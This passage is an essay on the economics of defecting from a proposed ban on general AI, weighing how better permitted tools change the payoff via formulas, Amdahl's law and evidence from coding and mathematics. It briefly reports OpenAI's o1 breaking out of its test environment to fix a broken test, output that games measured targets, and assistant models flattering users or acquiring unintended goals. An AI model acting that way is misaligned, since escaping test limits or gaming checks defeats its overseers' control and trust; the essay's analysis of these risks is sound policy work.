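# How advances in permitted AI tools change the payoff from breaking a ban on general AI

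## What the ban would allow and forbid, and what a defector stands to gain

A ban on general AI is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid general-purpose AI systems that act on their own but still let people build and use AI tools. No such ban is in force, and the proposals come mostly from people who fear that such systems would escape human control. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for building powerful tools instead. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research charity, have drafted treaty articles. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance toward AI far beyond human ability.

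A ban on general AI lasts only while the parties able to break it prefer to keep it. Under most proposals, the permitted tools would keep improving. Better tools might provide so much of the value of AI that cheating adds little. They might also leave a cheat with less work to do to build the forbidden system, or make building it more valuable. Which effect is strongest depends on what the ban forbids, who might break it, and how the gain compares with the risks of trying.

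### Tools and agents

The usual way of telling a tool from an agent comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

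On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, along with the likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky meant this to be reassuring, because programmers can leave out the acting step wherever they can separate it from the calculation. But this is a problem for a ban, because whoever holds the tool may be able to add that step back. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, a system administrator described doing this routinely, first writing a program that answers a question and then, once it answers reliably, giving it the power to do the job with as little human input as possible.

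Software that acts is common, though, and much of it worries nobody, so Aguirre looks for the danger in a combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). An auction bidding bot has only autonomy. A small language model has generality but little autonomy or skill. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, is highly competent but only at that game, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A system that could answer hard questions in any field but do nothing else, often called an oracle, would have generality and intelligence without autonomy. Aguirre would ban only systems with high levels of all three properties, but warns that pushing hard on one tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

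Here, tool AI means AI that either informs or assists people or acts only within a narrow task, and that lacks a high level of at least one of the three properties. A general agent is an AI that pursues open-ended goals across most domains with little human direction. Defection means building or using a general agent in breach of the ban, secretly or openly.

### Where the line falls

Authors who agree on the general idea put the line in quite different places. The strictest version forbids actions altogether. The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, takes tool AI to mean systems confined to pure computation, such as classification and prediction, with people approving and executing everything that follows. (Gwern expects such systems to lose to agents on both cost and intelligence.)

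A different test is whether AI replaces workers. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) uses a growth model, produced for the research organisation RAND, to contrast a "Tool World", where AI never fully replaces human workers or researchers, with an "Agent World", where it may replace them and owners can copy it as needed. Nobody has proposed these economic scenarios as a statute, but they imply a rule that AI may raise a worker's output without taking the worker's place.

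The MIRI draft limits computation and hardly mentions agency, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas inspectors can count chips and arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), slightly less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train freely. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Models that predate the agreement would stay usable,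 but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The coalition's technical body could grant exemptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the main limit.

Aguirre also proposes compute limits as a backstop, starting at 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind any output and 10^20 FLOP per second for running speed. The two proposals' training limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling threefold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold difference equals roughly six years of algorithmic progress.

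The table applies the four lines to three systems.

| What the line rules out | Driverless taxi | Expert-level oracle | Newly trained general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action by AI | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Full replacement of human workers | Forbidden | Allowed as an aid to people | Forbidden |
| High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Allowed, under ordinary regulation | Allowed, with safeguards | Forbidden at top-expert level |
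| Training above a compute cap | Allowed by exemption | Depends on training compute | Depends on training compute |

The choice of rule determines the permitted frontier, which is the most capable AI that people may lawfully build and use at a given date. The capability gap is the difference between what that frontier can do and what a general agent could do. The value gap is what that difference is worth to a particular actor in output, money or power. Under a no-actions rule, the capability gap includes driverless taxis and automated back offices, so a defector could profit from unremarkable technology. Aguirre's rule already allows these, so the gap includes only what requires the full combination.

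Where the ban draws the line also determines how much the permitted tools can improve. Aguirre's scheme encourages companies to develop narrow systems and passive systems as far as they can. The MIRI draft aims to keep general models roughly at their current level, so progress would come from narrow applications and better use of existing models. The worry that improving tools will undermine the ban therefore applies mostly to more permissive designs such as Aguirre's, although the MIRI draft's limits would also weaken if forbidden research continued in secret.

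All four bans were easier to describe as prohibitions on something new when they were written. General-purpose agents are in wide use in late 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among the year's results the conversion of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the autonomous discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. Companies build such systems because it makes business sense and their users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. So most of these bans would now take away something people have. The exceptions are bans that draw the line above today's agents or that spare existing models, as the MIRI draft does. Even there, Scher and colleagues concede that once somebody has trained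 a model able to automate much of AI development, controls on training would no longer be enough and the rules would also have to cover running models.

A defector that already has the banned system may be able to break the ban just by continuing to run it, without the research programme it would need to invent one. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their main threshold by mid-2025, and because developers had openly released many of them, the draft does not try to stop people from using them.

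### Who would break the ban, and for whose benefit

Treaty drafters worry most about defection by states. Scher and colleagues warn of countries outside the agreement and covert state-backed projects inside it. A country outside the agreement breaks no promise by building general AI, but the effect on everyone else is much the same. States want economic and scientific leadership, and Aguirre thinks they privately see general AI as a possible revolution in military affairs comparable to nuclear weapons.

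A firm's motive for breaking the ban is profit. In Aguirre's account, the largest prize is a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual output, taken by automating the labour that now produces it. But a general agent is hard to sell while keeping it secret, so the firm might have to use it in-house, for trading or research, and pass the results off as the work of lawful tools.

The third potential defector is a faction within a government, such as a security service or the circle around a ruler. It could gain power over its compatriots, and the country as a whole might end up worse off even if the project succeeded. Scher and colleagues describe a commercial version of this, in which one to ten people control an obedient superintelligence.

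In each case the private gain differs from the social gain, and only the private gain gives a defector reason to break the ban. Some of what a defector wins, such as market share, bargaining power or territory, is taken from others, so it benefits the defector in full but adds nothing to the total. A defector that loses control of its system can lose at most everything it has, and it may ignore the harm to billions of other people when deciding whether to defect. Sytsma's model compares whole economies and assumes that the agents are safe, so it helps show what a society gives up under a ban, but only indirectly what a defector would gain.

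### The payoff

One formula puts the considerations together:

payoff = s[(1 − r)G − rL] − (1 − s)P − K

The defector has a chance s of getting a general agent before others stop it, and G is the value gap. If it succeeds, it has a chance r of losing control of the agent, and L is what it would then lose. P is the penalty if others stop it in time, and K is the cost of the attempt, which it incurs either way. The defector's expected payoff is the chance of success times the net value of success, minus the chance of failure times the penalty, minus the cost of the attempt. A payoff of zero represents keeping to the ban and using the best lawful tools while everyone else does the same.

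All these quantities are the defector's own estimates. Aguirre claims that such systems would absorb power rather than grant it, which amounts to putting r close to one. In that case, nobody sensible would defect, however large the prize. But a ruler who puts r at one in fifty will be tempted to defect even if that estimate is wrong.

Solving for G shows how large the gap has to be before defection pays:

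G > rL/(1 − r) + [(1 − s)P + K] / [s(1 − r)]

The payoff depends on more than the size of the gap. As an invented example, let G be 100, s one half, r one tenth, L 200, P 40 and K 10. The payoff is then 5, and the gap needed to break even is about 89. Now suppose that better tools halve the gap to 50 but also raise s to 0.8 and cut K to 5. The payoff rises to 7, and the gap needed to break even falls by more than half, to about 40.

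Better tools could plausibly move every term, and several of them in either direction:

- **The value gap, G,** shrinks if tools take over the most valuable work. It grows if the steps still left to people hold back ever faster machinery; Genewein and colleagues expect such tasks to become bottlenecks and so to raise the pressure to automate them.
- **The chance of arriving in time, s,** depends on breakout time, which is how long the defector needs to get from permitted capability to a general agent, and on the response window, the time others have to detect the attempt and answer it. Tools may speed up the defector, the inspectors or both. In a model of an AI pause by the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, growth in computing power alone cuts the time a secret project needs to reach the frozen frontier from 12 months to under 6 within two years.
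- **The chance of losing control, r,** might fall, since Karnofsky thought that a sufficiently good tool could help solve the safety problem itself. That would be welcome in most respects, but it makes defection more attractive.
- **The loss, L,** probably rises, because an actor made rich by lawful tools has more to lose.
- **The penalty, P,** rises if punishment includes exclusion from those tools. The MIRI draft would deny outsiders the chips to run advanced AI, and that exclusion hurts more as the lawful uses become more valuable. It hurts less if the offender can supply itself.
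- **The cost, K,** most likely falls. Genewein and colleagues put the decline in the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at fourfold a year or more, which would turn a billion-dollar job into a quarter-million-dollar one in six years.

Given these changes, the payoff could follow any of three paths as the permitted tools advance. It could rise throughout, if each improvement makes keeping the remaining human steps a greater disadvantage and breaking the ban easier. It could fall throughout, if the tools meet most demands early and life under the ban becomes too good to risk. Or it could rise and then fall. In the invented example, if the gap shrinks again, from 50 to 30, and everything else stays at its second set of values, the payoff drops from 7 to about −7. A ban on that path would be in most danger partway through, when breaking it had already become easy but the permitted tools had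 not yet caught up with general AI.

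## Why removing the last human step can become more valuable

The argument that better tools make a ban harder to keep rests largely on Amdahl's law, a rule about computer hardware that dates back to the engineer Gene Amdahl in 1967. Speeding up one part of a process brings smaller and smaller gains, because the parts that stay slow take up more and more of the total time. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the law to people who supervise software. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. Once the algorithm is very good, the only large gain left comes from replacing the overseer. A firm may then accept a replacement that is worse in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

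People can also lower the quality of the result. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves their programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Dropping the human player would have weakened a team early in this history but strengthened it later.

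### A worked example

Suppose a job takes one day, with a person's work accounting for 20% of the time and a tool's work for 80%. If better tools do their part k times as fast, the job takes 0.2 + 0.8/k days. A general agent that also did the person's part k times as fast would finish in 1/k days. Dividing the time with a person by the time without one gives the speed-up from removing the human step:

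speed-up = 0.2k + 0.8

With the original tools (k = 1), removing the person doesn't make the job any faster. At k = 10 the job goes 2.8 times as fast without the person, and at k = 100 it goes 20.8 times as fast. If the person stays involved at k = 100, their part takes up 96% of the job's total time.

The time saved on a single job levels off even as the speed-up grows. It is 0.2 − 0.2/k days, or 0.18 at k = 10 and 0.198 at k = 100, and can never exceed the 0.2 days that the person took. Somebody who needs one report by tomorrow therefore gains almost nothing from the later improvements. The growing speed-up matters to somebody who can fill the freed time with more jobs, or who must decide before a rival does.

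An organisation that only wants more output can instead hire more people to work on different jobs at once. The human step then costs it wages but no longer limits its output. But extra staff do not make any single job finish sooner, so a trading firm slowed by its human overseer cannot speed up each trade by hiring ten overseers.

Removing a person does not always require a general agent. A trading algorithm that acts alone is narrow enough to stay legal under Aguirre's rule, so only human work that requires general ability adds to the payoff from breaking the ban. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If narrow systems could together do most of this work, as the researcher Eric Drexler has argued, a defector would gain little additional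 speed from general AI.

The calculation also assumes that the human step always takes 0.2 days. Better tools might shorten it by summarising the options or flagging likely errors. If they make the person m times as fast, the speed-up from removing the person falls to 0.2k/m + 0.8. With k at 100 and m at 10, the speed-up is 2.8 times instead of 20.8. The payoff from removing the human step therefore keeps growing only while tools speed up the rest of the work more than they speed up the person.

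Tools can also reduce the number of points at which a person has to step in. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A firm can give several consecutive steps to AI and have a person check only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI runs the whole chain again. In one example, the AI succeeds 95% of the time on the first step, 30% on the second and 90% on the third. When each step is assigned separately, the first two take less working time if a person does them, and the whole job takes 35.4 units. Giving all three to the AI takes only 15.6 units, even though the chain needs about four attempts on average, because the person never has to do the time-consuming first step or stop to deal with the second.

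So the AI takes over a step that people do better, much as Gwern predicted. Demirer and colleagues also find signs of this in practice. When similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is more likely to perform the one whose neighbouring steps it also performs. But a person still checks the result at the end of every chain, and many versions of a ban would allow this. Most of the human work in the example disappears even though this last human step remains. Removing it too would not be worthwhile, because about three in four attempts would deliver a faulty result.

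### How easily tools can replace the human step

In the worked example, a faster tool can never make up for a missing person. Economists use a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function to cover other cases. With H for the amount of human-type work, M for the amount of tool-type work and Y for output, it is:

Y = [0.2H^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.8M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a producer swaps between human work and tool work. When the price of human work rises by 1% relative to tool work, a firm that minimises its costs cuts its ratio of human to tool work by σ%. Production needs the two in nearly fixed proportions when σ is near zero, while either can readily replace the other when σ is very high.

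Under the ban, H stays at 1 while M rises to k. A general agent raises both to k, so output is also k. At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to the worked example, and an agent multiplies output by 0.2k + 0.8, which grows without limit as k rises. At σ = 2 the multiple is k/(0.8√k + 0.2)², which levels off at about 1.56. The table gives the multiple for four values of σ.

| σ | Tools 10 times as fast | Tools 100 times as fast | As tools keep improving |
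|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 50 | Grows without limit |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 20.8 | Grows without limit |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.51 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.49 | Never exceeds 1.56 |

At σ = 2, the relative payoff from defecting has a ceiling because the human step is optional. Output without any human work would still be 64% of M, so an agent that does everything can never produce more than 1/0.64 times as much. At σ = 0.5, output without human work is zero. The relative payoff grows without limit only if tools are poor substitutes for the human step (σ ≤ 1).

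Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that most production is like this. They call tasks weak links when σ is below one, because even infinite output of every other task would leave total output finite. The weak links that matter for a ban are necessary steps that people still do at human speed and that limit the whole process. Jones gives the example of the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and he explains the continued demand for radiologists in the same way. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more, because their job includes much more than reading scans.

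The evidence on σ comes from studies of labour and capital in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of earlier estimates that puts the average at 0.3, and recent studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. They also note that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is what we would expect if σ is low, because a plentiful input earns a smaller share of income when scarce inputs limit output.

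These studies mostly cover machines that could not read, write or plan, so they are weak evidence about an AI tool and the person who approves its work. But they suggest that the wording of a ban matters. Jones and Tonetti treat the published estimates as upper bounds on their own elasticity, σ, because the estimates include the effect of firms moving whole tasks from people to machines. A ban on replacing workers would prevent those moves and leave only the lower elasticity, making the human step a tighter limit and breaking the ban more rewarding. If a ban instead let narrow systems take over one task after another, tools would be better substitutes for people.

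### Output, ratios and value

Whether the payoff grows also depends on what the defector wants. The next table compares three measures of the gain from removing the human step. The last row assumes a simple form of diminishing returns, in which the value of output Y is 1 − 1/Y, so going from one unit to two adds 0.5 and going from ten to twenty adds only 0.05.

| Gain from a general agent | σ = 0.5, k = 10 | σ = 0.5, k = 100 | σ = 2, k = 10 | σ = 2, k = 100 |
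|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output | 6.4 | 95 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Output as a multiple of the tool user's | 2.8 | 20.8 | 1.34 | 1.49 |
| Extra value with diminishing returns | 0.18 | 0.198 | 0.034 | 0.005 |

A firm that can sell everything it makes at a steady price cares about the amount of extra output, which keeps growing even when tools are good substitutes. In a contest that the stronger side wins, the multiple by which output rises matters more. That multiple also determines the payoff for anyone who values each doubling of output equally, which is a mild form of diminishing returns.

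With the steeper form in the table, the gain at σ = 0.5 levels off at 0.2. At σ = 2, it peaks at about 0.066, when tools are roughly two and a half times as fast as at the start, then falls towards zero. So with the same good tools and the same ban, an actor with modest wants would be most tempted to break the ban early on, while an actor that can always use more output would be more tempted every year.

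*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) reaches a similar result for output, using a model in which people with different levels of knowledge form firms. The AI can either work independently or only advise people, as a ban might require. Total output is strictly higher when the AI can work independently. If it can only advise and computing power is plentiful, there are too few people to advise, so some computers stand idle and the rental price of computers falls to zero. An extra computer then adds no output, but an independent AI could use it, so the output gap should widen as the number of computers grows.

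The two kinds of AI benefit different people, however. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the least knowledgeable workers do best when AI can only advise, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable do best with independent AI, which takes over routine work for them. A country could therefore lose a growing amount of output to a ban that many of its workers have good reason to keep.

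### Freedom to act as a source of intelligence

So far we have assumed that the general agent does the tool's part of the job no better than the tool does. Gwern expects the agent to do better, because a system that can act can also learn and reason more efficiently. An agent that did everything twice as fast as the best permitted tools would double every multiple in the two tables.

Gwern offers a short proof that an agent need never be worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should at least match a tool. The proof doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is, so Gwern relies on examples for that. A system that picks its own training examples may need far fewer of them. On one toy problem, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) examples instead of 1/ε, so an error rate of one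 in a thousand takes around ten examples instead of around a thousand. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from recorded games, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. YouTube's largest single-launch improvement in two years came when it began choosing recommendations for their later effects on viewers instead of only predicting the next video.

Most of these actions take place inside a computer. The system chooses which data to examine, how long to compute or how to set up its own training, and only the strictest bans would forbid that. AlphaGo is narrow enough to count as tool AI. Gwern argues convincingly that a tool limited to passive prediction would fall behind, but Aguirre's rule would let narrow tools use many of the same techniques.

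Large language models later acquired much of their general ability by predicting fixed collections of text, with no freedom to act, which counts against the argument. Gwern replies that people wrote the text, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate agents.

More recent models gain a great deal from being able to try things out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company's Claude models repeatedly rewrite, run and time a piece of training code to make it as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Both models were free to run the code, so the improvement came from better models rather than greater freedom. But a model that had to wait for a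 person to run each attempt would have worked much more slowly, and the better the model, the more it would have lost by waiting.

Anthropic also reports that the amount of code each engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself. Before then, engineers had copied and pasted its suggestions. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The models also improved over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from letting them run code.

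Training AI tools to be more effective may also make them behave more like agents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes this tendency and reports that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This fits Aguirre's warning that pushing hard to increase one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

The plans that a capable tool produces could have a similar effect. *Tools want to become agents*, an online post, imagines someone asking such a tool for the best plan to reach a goal. The tool is the most useful resource its owner has, so the best plan will often involve letting it act, and that plan gets better as the tool becomes more capable. The argument requires only that the tool search very widely for plans, not that it have desires, as the title might suggest. A commenter objected that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells,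 does not give directions to Timbuktu. That is a fair objection for narrow tools, but a general adviser would have far more plans to choose from.

### Checking as the step that stays scarce

Checking the machine's work may be the human step that lasts longest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. Verification depends on human time and experience, so its cost falls much more slowly, and more and more work becomes cheap for machines to do but too expensive for people to check. The first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds, but long tasks with high stakes are much harder to judge.

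The supply of good checkers may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to take over the junior work that people learn from to become experts, while existing experts turn their knowledge into training data for the AI systems that will replace them.

Software companies are already running into this limit. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems. Human review has since become the constraint there, and the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and was handling 275 million a week by mid-2026. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says that the hard part of engineering has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. One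 response is to slow the machines down. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes an open-source project, Pi, that automatically rejects code from anyone not already trusted.

By Amdahl's reasoning, a defector would gain most by removing a slow human check, but a general agent's work needs checking too. Suppose that half of the person's 0.2 days in the worked example goes on checks that the agent's owner would still want. The agent then takes 0.1 + 0.9/k days, and the speed-up from defecting is only 1.5 at k = 10 and 1.9 at k = 100. The speed-up stays below 2 however good the technology becomes. Keeping even a small amount of human checking limits a payoff that would otherwise grow indefinitely.

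A defector could skip the checks and get the full speed-up, but it would make more errors and run a greater risk of losing control of the system. Catalini and colleagues think competition will push many firms to skip checks even without a ban, because a firm keeps the profit from unchecked work while other people bear much of the risk. They also warn that some of the output will be counterfeit, meaning that it meets every measured target but doesn't do what anyone wanted. A firm might sell such work before the faults appear, but a government that relied on it for its own planning could not pass the loss on to anyone else.

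Catalini and colleagues argue that having AI check AI, the obvious solution, produces false confidence, because a checker trained in much the same way as the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors. Automated review can still help. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But the company attributes that code to its engineers, so the result is little evidence of how well Claude catches its own mistakes.

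If automated checking worked well, people who kept to the ban could use narrow AI checkers too, which would shorten their own human step and reduce the advantage a defector gains by removing it. If it worked badly, the defector would also need human checkers, and a secret project would find it hard to recruit many. The large speed-ups therefore remain mainly where a fast answer with some mistakes is worth more than a reliable late one, as is often the case in trading and combat.

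## How much of the value capable tools already capture

Better tools may also leave a defector with less to gain, because nobody can earn much by solving a problem that lawful tools have already solved. This assumes that people use each new generation of tools on the most valuable problems it can handle. The problems left over for a general agent are then worth less and less, so the value gap shrinks even if the agent would still be more capable.

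Suppose ten problems are ranked by value, with the first worth 100, the second 50, the third 33, and so on down to the tenth, which is worth 10. Tools that solve the top three capture 63% of the total value, but tools that solve only the bottom three capture 11%. The argument therefore works only if the tools can solve the most valuable problems.

It also treats the problems as separate and the list as fixed. A new drug design is worth little until doctors have tested it on patients, so if tools only speed up design, most of the value still depends on the trials. If a general agent could do things nobody had thought to list, the gap could widen even as the tools caught up on everything else.

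### Services in place of an agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case that tools could provide nearly all the value of general AI. Drexler argues that people value an AI system for what it does, whether that is driving a car, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent, and that no single job needs every skill. People do need a way to add skills as new demands come up. Drexler treats this as another service, provided by software that designs, trains, tests and upgrades other software. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" could do whatever a general agent could do. An agent that did all its own development internally would be harder to build and check, so Drexler sees no compelling practical reason to want one.

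Drexler also answers part of Gwern's argument that systems learn more when they are free to act. Self-driving cars act all the time, but they do not learn individually. The manufacturer collects experience from the whole fleet, trains an improved version centrally and can test it before release. With N cars on the road, it gathers a given amount of experience in about 1/N of the time one car would need. The cars stay narrow and do not have to rewrite themselves while driving.

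Drexler defines the services as comprehensive in the same sense that a general agent is general, so we should expect them to match one. But it is unclear whether a ban would allow them. They include agents with bounded jobs and a service that coordinates all the others. A collection that could take on almost any project and run it with little human direction would be a general agent, however many parts it had. Drexler accepts that there is no clear line between such services and a general agent. If a ban allowed the whole collection, the value gap would be close to zero, but only because the ban would forbid very little.

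The development of large language models also weakens the case. Drexler expected developers to build broad ability out of specialised parts, because a single agent that did everything would be more complicated. But one large language model can do many different jobs. The lawful services may already run on the same general model, so a defector may not need to invent a unified agent to replace them.

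### Waiting for the rest

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people have barely begun to exploit the general AI systems they already have. Many of the most capable systems are also narrow, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions. Aguirre thinks the world has millions of human geniuses who could do far more with better tools, so it does not need a data centre full of artificial ones. Developers could also combine narrow parts into something broad and capable, as long as people can monitor how the parts work together and make the important decisions themselves. A defector could still gain by removing those people, but only in work where they slow down the rest.

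Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and that this would be a real loss. But Aguirre argues that humanity can wait until it knows how to build general AI safely, because almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits and a mistake made in a hurry could be permanent.

That is a good argument for a society that expects to last a long time, but a defector may be less patient. Someone who discounts future benefits at 5% a year loses 39% of a benefit's value by waiting ten years for it. A ruler who discounts them at 20% a year, perhaps because of illness or fear of a coup, loses 84%. Better tools would reduce this loss by shortening the wait. If they bring a cure forward from ten years away to three, the impatient ruler loses 42% of its value rather than 84%.

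Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed a tool called Scientist AI that would keep most of a general agent's intelligence without its goals. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, explains that companies usually train AI models to be pleasing assistants, which gives the models a stake in the effects of what they write. Such models may flatter users or acquire goals nobody intended. The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, would instead learn only to model the world accurately. It would suggest theories that fit the evidence, answer questions and state how uncertain its answers are, and people would decide what to do with them.

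If the Predictor worked, a chemist could ask which of a thousand compounds was most likely to bind to a protein, and a finance minister could compare the likely effects of several taxes. The gap in value between the Predictor and a banned agent would then come mostly from speed and labour, since the two would understand the world about equally well. But the evidence so far concerns the Predictor's safety, not how useful it would be compared with an agent of the same size. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that the Predictor would make honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The guarantees do not stop someone from turning the Predictor into an agent by adding the acting step.

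### A test in mathematics

Recent results in mathematics show how much a general model can do with only brief action in the outside world, or none. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts covered 372 groups of results. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and each result took, on average, about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of reasoning.

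*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs. Only about a fifth were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching many cases. OpenAI supplied complete computer-checkable proofs for 42% of the problems. It soon withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others.

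These results support the idea that tools can solve valuable problems early, at least if we measure value by what mathematicians care about. The model solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. That is 18%, compared with about 9% of all the problems OpenAI tried, although OpenAI may have chosen problems that it expected the model to solve.

The results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, much less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem can take. Finding the solutions in an earlier batch, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took about $2,000 worth of model output. People then used the same model to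 turn those arguments into papers.

Genewein and colleagues expect falling prices to turn most of the mental work that today's AI can do into a commodity sold by many interchangeable suppliers. That would make defection much less profitable. If anyone can buy a proof or a working program for a few dollars, a defector cannot charge much more for one produced by an illegal agent. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where a cheap older model may be useless against an opponent with a better one.

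It is less obvious that a ban would allow OpenAI's model in the first place:

- **A ban on all actions** would let the model return a proof for people to use. It would not let the model run programs of its own along the way.
- **A ban on replacing workers** might forbid the model. People chose the problems, but the model did everything from the first idea to the finished paper, which is a large part of a research mathematician's job.
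- **Aguirre's rule** would probably allow the model as a passive oracle, with strong safeguards. It is very general and very capable, but working on one fixed question for a few hours takes little autonomy. If its owner could easily set it to work on longer and more open-ended projects, however, it would be hard to argue that the model itself lacked autonomy. Aguirre was also confident about managing lawful tools only while they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of 2025.
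- **The MIRI draft** would allow the model only if its developer had finished training it before the agreement. A system so far ahead of DeepSeek-V3 almost certainly took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody could lawfully train its successor.

The shrinking-gap argument therefore gets much of its support from a system that two of the four rules might exclude.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to tools. People can state a problem precisely, and a computer can often check the answer, so a success rate of 9% is good enough. A drug company could not rely on the same success rate, because finding out which drugs were good would take years of trials.

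Solving a famous problem also doesn't necessarily produce anything useful. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, but in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to use it soon. He does expect practical uses once mathematicians understand the new ideas, or if people let AI understand and apply them instead. Human readers would need a long time to do this for 722 manuscripts. Tools may have captured most of the value of finding proofs while increasing the value of an agent that can read and apply them all.

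### From assistants to agents in software

Programmers have used both assistants and agents for paid work, so software offers the best evidence of the difference in value between them. An assistant suggests code while the programmer does the job. A coding agent takes an instruction, edits the files, runs the program and tries to fix its mistakes before reporting back.

The early trials measured the value of assistants. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those randomly chosen to use GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code, took 71 minutes on average, while the others took 161. Such tools handle small, self-contained jobs like this one best.

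The effect in ordinary work seems smaller. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about ten percentage points, so the true effect could easily have been half as large.

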